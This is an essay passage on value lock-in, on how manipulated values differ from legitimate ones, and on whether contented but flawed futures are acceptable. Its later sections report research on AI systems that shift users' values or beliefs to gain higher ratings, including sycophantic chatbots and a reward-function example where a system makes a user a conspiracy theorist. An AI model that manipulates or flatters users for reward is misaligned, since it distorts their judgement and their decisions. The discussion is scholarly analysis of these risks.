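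Copying would protect the stored minds from decay. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the institution restores whatever the majority of copies show. The chance of an error falls to about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep the copies far apart to prevent one meteor from hitting several of them.

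An AI system that learns about a changing world may come to interpret old words differently, even if those words are stored perfectly. To avoid this, the institution could restart the original mind whenever a hard case arose. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

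Long lives could have a similar effect. Forethought imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. How much death has limited dictators is uncertain. Forethought cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would have held power for only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

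Even people willing to die could pass on their values exactly if they could choose their successors' preferences. Max Planck suggested that science usually progresses because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. Forethought raises the possibility that moral progress works the same way. If it does, designing the next generation to agree with the present one could end moral progress.

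People might also make their own values permanent. Someone could give himself a preference to obey a religious teacher and to keep that preference. He would then have Omohundro's reason to resist any later change. People who aren't fanatics might do this too, because Forethought thinks there might be strong social pressure to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever views one's community finds repugnant. In the utopia, a young couple might adopt such a horror of the banned experience to reassure their neighbours that they would never want it.

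Finally, AI could enforce a settlement. A dominant government could build an AGI whose goal was to uphold a constitution, put it in charge of the army and police, and keep copies of the original to check that its successors hadn't drifted. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way. The usual causes of upheaval might then fade. New inventions would stop unsettling society once people had discovered everything important, and conquest would no longer be a threat if one power ruled everywhere or if defence had become much easier than attack.

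Leaders wouldn't need all of this at the beginning. Forethought describes leaders who can secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. If the periods keep doubling, seventeen of them cover more than a million years. The leaders would still need to succeed every time, and with a 95% chance of surviving each period, they would have a 42% chance of surviving all seventeen. If the chance for each period were 99%, they would have an 84% chance.

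These are claims about what technology would allow, and Forethought says little about how likely people are to use it. Most of these methods require giving an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to do that. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power ruling Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so nothing would be locked in for ever. Even if he is right, values could stay locked in throughout the test case, which lasts only a thousandth of that time.

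### Stability for the right reasons

The political philosopher John Rawls cared about why an arrangement lasts as well as whether it does. Two churches might tolerate each other only because neither is strong enough to win a war. Both see toleration as second best, and either might start persecuting the other if it grew stronger. Rawls called this kind of balance of power a modus vivendi. But if each church comes to believe, from its own doctrine, that nobody should be forced to worship, toleration can survive a change in their relative strength. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus and described it as stable for the right reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* cites a real example, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 declaration that everyone has a right to religious freedom.

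Rawls (1987) argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that a settlement based only on people's interests depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". Some political scientists reply that self-interested citizens can sustain a democracy even when power shifts between them. Lock-in technologies would weaken Rawls's argument further, because a treaty enforced by AI systems could keep two hostile churches at peace for a million years. Rawls also thought that a society could maintain agreement on a single religion or philosophy only through the oppressive use of state power. A government that designed its citizens could achieve such agreement without oppressing anyone in the usual sense.

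An arrangement's survival therefore doesn't show that people have good reasons for supporting it. Rawls assumed that agreement is free and willing when people's considered convictions support it in what he called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is in this state when her judgements about particular cases and her general principles all support one another. The equilibrium is narrow if she has only made her original beliefs coherent, and wide if she has also considered the main rival theories.

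The utopia's citizens could easily reach a narrow equilibrium, because the same teachers gave them their principles and their judgements. A wide equilibrium would be harder to reach and would count for more, but even a citizen who had read every philosopher wouldn't know what the banned experience is like. Rawls also thought that people must be able to endorse their society's basic arrangements freely, and not because someone dominates them, manipulates them or keeps them uninformed. The ban keeps everyone uninformed about the thing it forbids, so if we apply his condition strictly, nobody's support for the ban is stable for the right reasons, however sincere the founders were.

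### Whether a good future must survive reflection

One might argue that reflective stability is necessary for a good settled future, even if it isn't sufficient. The argument is that people's values stay at V in a settled future, but change from V to R(V) if people are free to reflect. So either R(V) = V or somebody is preventing reflection, which no good society would do.

But a future can be settled while its inhabitants' values keep changing. If R(x) = 1 − x, a civilisation might alternate for ever between solemn and playful centuries, all of them excellent. Forethought suggests that it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The civilisation would then need only a lasting commitment to those sources, so that people didn't vote to abolish voting or reason their way into giving up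 moral reflection. This requirement is much weaker than R(V) = V, but a good society would find it hard to stay good without it.

A moral realist can also deny that good values must survive reflection. Suppose a kind and happy people would all become egoists if they read Carlsmith's novel. Their values aren't reflectively stable, but their society may be excellent as long as nobody reads the novel. An idealising subjectivist would find this harder to say, because she might have to treat the egoists they would become as the authority on what is good for them.

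Even on the realist's view, their good fortune may not last. If the novel has a one in 10,000 chance of spreading in any century, the chance that it doesn't spread in a million years is about 37%. They could ban the novel, but then they would resemble the utopia's founders, who also believed they were protecting decent people from something dangerous.

As with their everyday approval of the ban, the utopia's citizens would learn more from failing the test than from passing it. If they stopped supporting the ban after a few years of open debate, having judged the arguments by their own standards, they would have a strong reason to repeal it.

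## Telling acceptable changes of value from manipulation

Suppose a citizen of common-sense utopia still supports the ban after years of open debate. She may support it because a grandmother she admired talked it over with her, or because an official put a drug in her water. Her endorsement would be equally firm either way, but most people would think it worth much less if it came from the drug. If we could explain why, we might be able to sort altered humans' endorsements by how they arose, without first deciding whether the ban is a good idea.

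### Identifying with a desire

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes he could resist it. The other is just as addicted but delighted about it, and would try to renew the addiction if it began to fade. Frankfurt thought only the second takes the drug of his own free will, because he identifies with his desire, meaning he wants it to be the one he acts on.

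This test depends only on a person's present attitudes, so nearly all altered humans who are content would pass it. If a man supports the ban and is glad that he does, he identifies with his support, whether it came from his grandmother or from the water.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) illustrates what is troubling about this with a thought experiment. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth values just like Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she reflects on her new values, she endorses them as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers.

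Mele thinks that Ann's devotion to philosophy is autonomous and Beth's isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her own values and left her with values she can't shed. Frankfurt later accepted that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character, and that this person would then be responsible for what she did with it. This is more reasonable than it sounds, since we might well blame Beth if she stole a colleague's ideas. But her enthusiasm for philosophy doesn't show that the dean did nothing wrong, and people who defend a transition by pointing to how happy everyone is with it are relying on the same kind of evidence.

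Mele's test has trouble with people who had no earlier values to bypass. He later imagined a goddess who assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes will perform a particular act thirty years later. The man grows up normally, and nobody interferes with him after conception. Philosophers disagree about whether he acts freely. The digital worker whose makers designed her to love serving is in a similar position. She had no earlier values to bypass either, so if her makers wronged her, they did it in some other way.

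### Learning where a desire came from

John Christman also thinks the history of a desire matters, but he lets the person who has the desire judge that history. In a 1991 paper he asked whether she would have resisted the desire's development if she had paid attention to the process. In later work he asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she learned how it arose. Alienation is stronger than mild disapproval. She would experience the desire as a foreign constraint and want to be rid of it.

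Christman's test distinguishes well between the following two cases. A man who learns that he likes a brand of watch because of an advertisement he saw as a boy probably won't mind, and will keep the watch. A woman who learns that she despises her sister because an aunt lied to her may be horrified and no longer regard the contempt as her own.

The test works less well for Beth. If she learns about the brainwashers, she will judge what they did by her new values and may well be grateful to them. Christman can reply that her reflection doesn't count, because he requires reflection to be undistorted. But we then need a way to tell which influences distort reflection and which improve it, and we wanted to use the test for that.

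The test works best when the manipulator has changed very little. A woman who has been given one new opinion can still judge it by her other values and feel alienated from it, but if all her values were replaced at once, she would have none of the old ones left to judge by. Thorough manipulation would therefore pass the test more easily than partial manipulation, unless we also count how she would have reacted before the change.

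### Taking part in the change

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work at acquiring a value they don't yet have. A student in a classical music class may be bored by symphonies and promise herself chocolate if she stays awake through one. She knows chocolate is a poor reason to listen, but she relies on it until she can appreciate the better reason, which she only dimly grasps so far. Callard calls reasons of this kind proleptic. If the student comes to love symphonies, her love is partly her own achievement.

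This separates the student from Beth, who did nothing to acquire her love of work. It also separates the student from someone who drifts through a long series of small changes, approving of each one but perhaps never having any idea where they lead. The student had some idea from the start and kept correcting it.

However, people can take part in becoming worse. A recruit to a death squad might work just as patiently at overcoming his pity, with cigarettes as the reward instead of chocolate. And many good changes don't involve aspiration. A man who has never liked children may hold his newborn niece and within a week be willing to do anything for her. It would be strange to discount his love because he didn't work at it or want it beforehand.

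### Whether any message would have worked

Carlsmith considers a simpler test, which came out of a discussion with Carl Shulman. It counts against a method of persuasion if the method would have worked for any message. Suppose Bob is such a fiery orator that he could persuade his audience of anything. He persuades them to keep the ban, but if someone had paid him to argue for lifting it, they would have wanted it lifted.

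When there is a fact to get right, it is easy to see why the ability to persuade people of either side is a problem. If Bob could convince people equally well that a bridge is safe or unsafe, their confidence is no evidence of whether it is safe. Carlsmith points out that a subjectivist about value can't explain the problem this way when Bob changes people's values. But she could still complain that Bob's speech didn't appeal to anything his listeners already cared about.

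The test also gives some odd results. People grow attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few of us think less of someone's love for Leeds because she would have loved Lyon had she grown up there. Conversely, some messages may take over people's minds because of their content. A conspiracy theory in which every doubt is part of the plot is hard to escape for that reason, and it wouldn't work with any other content.

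### The novel, the bliss machine and childhood

Two of Carlsmith's examples are hard for all these tests. One is the novel that turns altruists into egoists. In the other, people who spend time in machines that produce bliss regularly come to think that doing so is the highest good. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, these machines needn't deceive anyone. They change people's minds by giving their brains very strong reward signals, which Carlsmith supposes are no different in kind from those of travel, good food or romantic love.

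The novel does surprisingly well on these tests. The reader understands every sentence and uses her own judgement throughout, and a cookery book wouldn't have had the same effect. She later identifies with her egoism and isn't embarrassed by where she got it. An altruist who still thinks the book corrupted her must object either to egoism itself or to some fault in the book that the tests miss.

The bliss machine's result depends on how we describe the machine. If the same signals had accompanied staring at a wall, users would presumably have come to praise that instead, so the method seems to work with any content. But a hedonist will say that the bliss is the content, that users have learned how good pleasure can be, and that a machine without pleasure would have convinced nobody.

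The table shows roughly how each test treats these cases and an ordinary religious upbringing.

| Test | Beth | Novel reader | Bliss-machine user | Child raised in a faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies with the value (Frankfurt) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Usually passes as an adult |
| Not alienated by its history (Christman) | Disputed | Passes | Disputed | Usually passes as an adult |
| Nobody bypassed her judgement (Mele) | Fails | Passes | Disputed | Fails, if it applies to small children |
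| Took part in the change (Callard) | Fails | Fails, unless she sought it | Fails, unless he sought it | Fails at first |
| Another message would not have worked | Fails | Passes | Disputed | Mostly fails |

The last column is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the tests strictly. A girl whose parents raise her as a Catholic in Cork would probably have become a Hindu if she had grown up in Varanasi. She takes little part in choosing her first values, and she acquires them before she can assess them. Her parents could say that they bypassed nothing, because a toddler has no developed judgement, but the designers of the digital worker could say the same. If failing any one of these tests disqualified an endorsement, almost nobody's endorsement would count.

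### Being able to turn back

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI and changing values, suggests a test that is less likely to count upbringing as manipulation. In her series *The Value Change Problem*, she argues that the legitimacy of a change depends on the process that produces it, and especially on how far the person can affirm or reject that process while it is going on. Legitimacy is therefore a matter of degree. The girl from Cork can argue with her parents at dinner, visit a friend whose family never goes to church, and stop believing at sixteen. Beth had no such opportunity. The novel's reader can put it down at page fifty and look for opposing arguments. The bliss-machine user's case depends on how easily he can spend a month outside the machine and think it over.

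Ammann wants AI systems neither to cause illegitimate changes of value nor to prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement matters because an AI system that shielded people from every influence would leave them with their original mistakes. By her standard, the utopia's citizens have had a partly legitimate education, because they are free to argue about the ban but the law prevents them from checking their opinion in the most obvious way.

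A process can leave someone free to stop while removing their wish to stop. Gandhi could refuse the sixth pill, but by then he is a little less inclined to. Ammann's test would have to account for this, perhaps with a question about whether the person at the start would have wanted a stronger safeguard against continuing. Conversely, someone who follows a very good argument may be unable to reject its conclusion, but that doesn't make the argument manipulative.

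Knowing how someone came to hold a value is therefore most useful for discounting endorsements. If we learn that brainwashers produced someone's approval of an arrangement, or that they could as easily have produced the opposite, we should stop treating that approval as a considered verdict. But even a faultless process doesn't show that the resulting values are good, as the novel's readers illustrate.

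### When the system changes its judge

These questions become practical when engineers train an AI system to satisfy people whose preferences it can affect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) states the problem formally. At each step, the system takes an action a, which moves the world from state s to state s′. The person has a cognitive state θ, which includes her beliefs, moods, preferences and anything else that affects her evaluations. She scores the step as R_θ(s, a, s′). Engineers usually assume a single fixed R and train the system to maximize the total score. If θ can change, the same step can have several scores, and somebody has to choose which θ to use.

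In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now scores each showing at −100, but he would score it at 100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and the system shows him conspiracy theories ten times in a row. If we use Bob's original values throughout, the total is −1,000. If we use the values he has at each step, the first showing scores −100 and the other nine score 100 each, for a total of 800. If we use his final values throughout, the total is 1,000.

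Carroll and colleagues argue that some recommender systems resemble the second method, because their designers train them to maximise people's clicks over time. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the third, since people rate a reply after it has had a chance to influence them.

Using Bob's original values would be a bad choice if he were a conspiracy theorist to begin with, because the system would then have a reason to keep him that way, and to change him back if he recovered. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would come to hate it.

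They compare eight ways to choose the scorer and find that each either rewards questionable influence or is too cautious. One way scores everything by a single privileged set of values, such as those of an idealised self, but someone then has to decide which set is right. The most cautious way allows a policy only if every person the user could become would rate it at least as highly as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

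They also notice that our judgment of an example can change while its numbers stay the same. Suppose the system drags Bob out of bed to go running, which he hates the first time and loves from then on. The scores are still −100 and 100, but most of us now agree with the later Bob. The mathematics makes it explicit that we must choose which Bob's judgment to use, but choosing requires information the scores leave out, such as what Bob has come to value or how the system changed him.

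### What people like at the time

Studies of real users have begun to measure this kind of influence, though more on opinions and decisions than on people's deepest values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values.

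A transcript rarely shows what someone authentically values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. For example, a chatbot that tells a user her partner is a narcissist and that she must leave him has the potential to replace her judgement with its own, even if she would have reached the same conclusion alone. Severe potential was rare. Its most common kind, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

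The classifiers also flagged signs of actual harm, with apparent adoption of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actions that seemed to go against the user's values in 0.018%. Some people sent a lover or relative a message the chatbot had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me", which is very close to what Christman means by alienation. But most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

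In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or made inauthentic judgements. We would partly expect this, because the signs the classifiers used to identify such harm often included regret.

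These figures are rough. The main classifier was within one level of the human label more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. People who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer to someone else, which a person might continue to endorse.

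Experiments can show more about cause and effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied AI systems that agree with users too readily. The preprint reported two experiments, and the version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

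Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the other experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. Telling these participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI system did not significantly change the effects.

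Cheng and colleagues measured what people thought and intended just after one conversation, so someone who felt entirely in the right then might have apologised a few days later. But the experiments show that a chatbot's flattery can change people's judgement and also raise their ratings of the chatbot. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings may therefore reward it for changing people's minds in ways they would later regret.

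A good rating is evidence that someone found a conversation pleasant or useful, and a bad one can reveal a harm they have already noticed. Neither can show whether they would approve after a year, after seeing how another adviser would have answered, or after learning how the conversation influenced them. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to different chatbots for several months, then interviewing them long afterwards and explaining what the chatbots had done. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and randomised trials. But even in a perfect follow-up, researchers would be asking Bob after he had changed, when he may be happy with his conspiracy theories.

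### Hearing one's own opinion back

AI systems also learn from the people they influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who are all estimating the same quantity. They never talk to one another, but each tells an AI system what she thinks. The system combines their opinions and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains her own opinion. She becomes more confident, the system learns from her new confidence, and the cycle repeats.

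The result depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the degree to which the system trusts each of them, and λ₂ is the degree to which they trust the system. A degree of 0.1 means treating the other party's opinion as a tenth as precise as that party claims. With 100 people and both degrees at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and everybody eventually reaches the truth. With both at 0.2, the product is 4, and the group is certain to miss the truth however much evidence its members collect, because the feedback amplifies early errors faster than new evidence can correct them.

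Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. One topic was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring sooner. The simulated people began in two opposed camps on this topic, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them held similar views. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the researchers found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. The drop fits the hypothesis, but in some cases variety grew over time, and a new release can change who uses a system and what they use it for.

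The mathematical model leaves out much that would help people escape. Real people talk to one another, check facts, and may trust a source less once they realise it is repeating what they told it. Unless moral realism is correct, it also isn't clear what it would mean to miss the truth about values. But the double counting occurs whether or not realism is correct. If a billion people support the ban and an AI adviser trained on their opinions agrees with them, its agreement adds very little to theirs.

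### Cultures that no longer need people

Whole cultures could change in a similar way without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. If AI systems come to produce, choose and consume most stories, news and arguments, a custom could spread without doing its human followers any good. It could also develop too quickly for people to learn to resist it. People's values might then change a great deal even if every AI system did what its makers intended.

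This argument may overstate how well the old safeguard worked. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in communities that survived well, and if Hanson is right, competition between cultures had already weakened before AI. It is also unclear who should judge the result. Kulveit and colleagues grant that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, so people raised in a culture made largely by AI might want exactly what it gives them. They answer that we can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare. That works if its members are sick or frightened, but if they are healthy and content, we would first have to agree on what welfare is. They also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture thrives but has little influence on the wider world, as "not obviously bad in and of itself".

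## Whether endorsement makes a shortfall acceptable

A family may be wrong to think that their house is the finest in the street. But if they like it and it harms nobody, it isn't obvious that anything needs fixing. Someone could defend a contented but flawed future in the same way:

1. Everyone who lives in the future endorses it.
2. Their endorsement is informed and free, and the arrangement they endorse did not produce it.
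3. A future is acceptable if nobody has a complaint against it.

The conclusion is that the shortfall is acceptable, however large it is.

The ban in common-sense utopia is a poor example for this argument, because nobody there knows what the banned experience is like, and Williams's principle casts doubt on acceptance taught by the state's own schools. The utopia's small size is a fairer test. Suppose the citizens lifted the ban long ago, have visited other stars, and have debated for centuries whether to settle them. They have passed every test we can think of for whether their values changed freely, and they would still rather stay in one solar system. On the total view, they are giving up nearly all the value within their reach.

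The argument also needs to show that the citizens endorse staying small in particular, not just their society as a whole, but it leaves out this step. A tenant, for example, may think her flat is good enough to keep and still complain about the leaking roof.

### When nobody has a complaint

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), supports the idea that complaints are what matter. On his view, an act is wrong if any principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Each person objects on her own behalf, and many small objections don't add up to a large one. In his best-known example, a man is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we must free him at once, however many people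 are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his.

If the citizens stay at home, the people who could have lived around other stars will never exist, so they cannot object. The citizens themselves are happy to stay, so their choice seems to wrong nobody.

Scanlon asks whether people could reasonably reject an arrangement, whether or not they do. A woman who does all the housework could reasonably object, even if she has thought about it freely and doesn't mind. The arrangement may well be acceptable because she doesn't mind, since she can waive her own complaint. But she can't waive her sister's. Likewise, if a hundred billion citizens each waive their own complaints, anyone else's complaints still stand.

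Scanlon also meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another. For example, he thought we could have good reasons, unrelated to anyone's claims, to protect a natural wonder. Even if the citizens wrong nobody by staying small, a contractualist can still think they are losing something of enormous value.

### Lives that people have to endorse

Ronald Dworkin offers a different kind of support in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), where he argues that nothing can make a person's life better unless she endorses it. Philosophers call this the endorsement constraint. If the state forces a man to pray and he sees no value in prayer, his life is no better for it, even if prayer is valuable. Similarly, the citizens would gain nothing from being forced into a grander way of life that they thought worthless.

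The constraint is probably too strict. A doctor who has saved hundreds of lives might, in a long depression, consider her career a waste. The constraint would then imply that her work has added nothing to her life, which is hard to believe. A weaker version, on which endorsement makes good things better, would avoid this result, but it would also allow that people can benefit from something they reject.

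Even the strict version doesn't make the original ban acceptable. Suppose a citizen's life is worth 40 under the ban and would be worth 100 with the banned experience, provided that she endorsed having it. By assumption she would love the experience if she tried it, so lifting the ban would give her the extra 60, even though she now approves of the ban. The constraint makes her endorsement necessary for a good life, but a life she endorses can still be far worse than another she would also endorse.

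Dworkin himself would have objected to the ban. He thought that living well means responding well to a challenge, and that other people don't improve the challenge by removing options before we see them, even if we never find out that they did.

He did allow that a child whose parents make her practise the piano may benefit if she later comes to value it. But he required the pressure to be limited, and he didn't count an endorsement if the method used to produce it had damaged the person's ability to judge. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) objects that these limits are arbitrary. The requirement about judgement, at least, seems well motivated, because without it anyone who could manufacture a person's endorsement of a change could claim that the change had improved her life.

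### Those who are never asked

The argument begins with "everyone who lives in the future", and it depends heavily on who that includes. Suppose the hundred billion citizens own ten trillion digital workers. If the workers count and nobody has consulted them, the citizens' unanimous vote for the constitution represents about 1% of the population.

Unlike the workers, a deer can't tell us whether it endorses a future. Requiring its endorsement would rule out every future with deer in it, but ignoring deer could make a future acceptable even if it treated them horribly. Scanlon considered letting a trustee object on behalf of a creature that can't speak for itself. A trustee could certainly object to the deer's pain, but it is less clear what she should say for a digital worker whose designers made it love its work, or for a being that may not be conscious.

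Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that AI systems that may have moral status could have a right to good treatment and could own themselves, so people would have to pay for their work. This would also make their endorsement slightly more informative, because a worker's decision to stay is better evidence of endorsement if the worker is free to leave. But that freedom wouldn't help much if the designers had made sure that no worker would ever want to leave.

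Even if we consulted every being that exists, nobody would object to some losses. Suppose the citizens lose interest in music and let the last recordings decay. Everyone who loved music is dead, and nobody alive misses it. A moral realist can say that something valuable is gone, and many subjectivists today would agree by their own standards, but no citizen has lost anything she wanted.

In an extreme case, the members of a society all freely decide not to have children, and machines look after the last of them in comfort. If a future is acceptable whenever nobody has a complaint, then this one is acceptable, and so is Bostrom's society of unconscious machines, where there may be nobody to complain. Some people will accept this conclusion, especially if they think we have no reason to create happy people. But anyone who thinks such an extinction would be a terrible loss must reject the third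 premise, unless "acceptable" means only that nobody is wronged.

### Accepting a future and choosing it

The argument is more convincing when the imperfect future already exists. In the small utopia, people's informed endorsement of their society gives them a claim to be left alone. If a neighbouring civilisation invaded and forced them to settle the galaxy, they would have a serious complaint, and an increase in total happiness would not answer it.

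Endorsement is much less useful as a justification for founders who have to choose a future. Suppose they can write either of two constitutions with equal effort, and the people born under each would endorse it. One leads to a life worth 40 for everyone and the other to a life worth 100. The founders can't justify the worse constitution by pointing out that its citizens will endorse it, because the same is true of the better one.

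People in a settled society also have attachments to it that its founders could not have had when they were planning it. Cohen's reasons for keeping what we already value apply to a city where people have lived for centuries, but not to one that exists only as a plan. So people can reasonably keep a future that it would have been wrong to choose. They should still fix whatever they easily can, since they can do that without giving up the society they have.

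### The nearest hill

Founders writing a constitution usually have to decide whether to take an improvement they can see or keep working towards something better that they can't see clearly. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that these aims will almost inevitably conflict.

In a reply to his critics, Gaus (2018) imagines a society that has to decide how to supply public goods, supply private goods, distribute income and allocate jobs. It can leave each decision to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements. At present a bureaucracy handles public goods and the market handles the rest. One group scores this arrangement at 50 for justice. Their ideal, which scores 100, leaves private goods to the market and puts everything else to a vote.

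A society could start by putting public goods to a vote. That would make it more like the ideal, but while incomes are still unequal, the rich might control the voting, and the score could fall to 40. It could instead let a bureaucracy distribute income. That might raise the score to 60, but Gaus counts it as a step away from the ideal because it gives power to experts instead of voters.

The conflict arises because the institutions affect one another. If each contributed to justice independently, every local improvement would also move society towards the best total. The same is true in the product model, where raising any factor raises the whole. Gaus borrows a model from biology in which changing one part can alter what the others contribute. The more parts there are and the more they interact, the more likely a society is to reach a local peak, where every small change makes things worse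 even though a much higher peak exists elsewhere.

Gaus also doubts that we know which society would be best. We understand societies like our own fairly well, but we can only guess how a very different one would work. As people approach their ideal, they are likely to revise it, and they may find that they have already passed something better. He thinks we should be wary of giving up a sure improvement for such an uncertain goal.

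His warning is persuasive for ordinary politics, where a government that accepts 60 today can try for 70 next year. It is less persuasive if accepting 60 means keeping it for a million years, because on that timescale a century spent at 40 hardly affects the total. If trying for 100 either succeeds or leaves people at 40 for good, the expected score is 100p + 40(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and this is higher than 60 if p is more than one third. If failure means extinction, with a score of 0, p has to be more than 60%. A stable future therefore makes it more important to aim high, but it also makes a mistake about the chance of success more harmful.

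### Climbing in a simulation

In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) used a computer model to compare these strategies. Each square on a 33-by-33 grid represented a possible society and had a value, and the grid had between one and nineteen peaks. A problem-solver moves to the best of the eight neighbouring squares and stops when none is better than its current one. An ideal-seeker knows where the highest peak is and moves to the best of the three neighbouring squares closest to that peak.

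All the ideal-seekers reached the ideal when they could move anywhere, compared with 35% of the problem-solvers, who on average stopped at about 73% of its value. The researchers then removed some of the squares, to represent societies that couldn't work in practice. After this change, 67% of ideal-seekers and 31% of problem-solvers reached the ideal. The ideal-seekers who failed ended up at 37% of its value on average, and the problem-solvers who failed at 56%. Averaging across those who reached the ideal and those who didn't gives about 79% for ideal-seekers and 70% for problem-solvers.

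The model doesn't show that settling for a local peak usually loses about 30% of the possible value, because an algorithm assigned the values and made neighbouring squares similar. If one flaw can remove most of a future's value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, real peaks could be much further below the ideal. The model also favours the ideal-seekers by giving them the location of the ideal, which Gaus says we don't know.

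About 15% of the ideal-seekers' steps left them below their starting point. If each step takes a generation, roughly one generation in seven lives in a worse society than the one their ancestors gave up in pursuit of the ideal. Those people have grounds for complaint, while everyone in a society that settled for something good but imperfect may be satisfied. If we judge only by complaints, we may therefore favour settling even when pursuing the ideal would be worth it.

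### Staying open

A society could also improve its ability to choose before it decides what future to aim for. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, agrees with Gaus that we can't identify the ideal confidently enough to pursue it. But he thinks solving one problem at a time can block later progress. For example, open borders and generous welfare might each make a country more just, but opening the borders first might reduce public support for welfare. He recommends institutions that are "better at getting better" because they try many solutions, keep the ones that work and learn from the rest.

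MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole future. A viatopia is a halfway stage at which a society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that an education will help. Similarly, MacAskill thinks almost any society would benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and to trade. He would add conditions that help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

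Common-sense utopia is rich and peaceful, and its science advances safely, so it already has most of what a viatopia needs. If its citizens kept the question of the ban open and let volunteers try the experience, it might well be a viatopia. They could go on living almost exactly as before, so staying open needn't mean giving up a good life now for a better one later.

It is hard to know whether a society is on track. A viatopia is defined by where it leads, and a society might have everything on MacAskill's provisional list and still go wrong. He also wants these institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. That is sensible, but it means deciding now what later generations shouldn't be able to change.

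Staying open also has drawbacks. People's values continue to drift, so those who finally decide may care about quite different things from those who postponed the decision, and not because they have learned anything. Leaving a question open can also lead to conflict. While nobody has decided who owns the rest of the solar system, any country that gets there first could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance. Forethought suggests agreements to delay such claims, but a country that keeps such an agreement may lose to one that breaks it.

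A society that waits might also lose what it has. Suppose the citizens could secure a future worth 0.4 today, but face a 2% risk of extinction each century if they wait. They have an 82% chance of surviving ten centuries, so waiting that long is worthwhile only if survivors would have more than about an 18% chance of reaching a future worth 0.9 instead of 0.4. Their chance of surviving fifty centuries is only 36%, so waiting that long would be a mistake even if survivors were certain to reach the better future.

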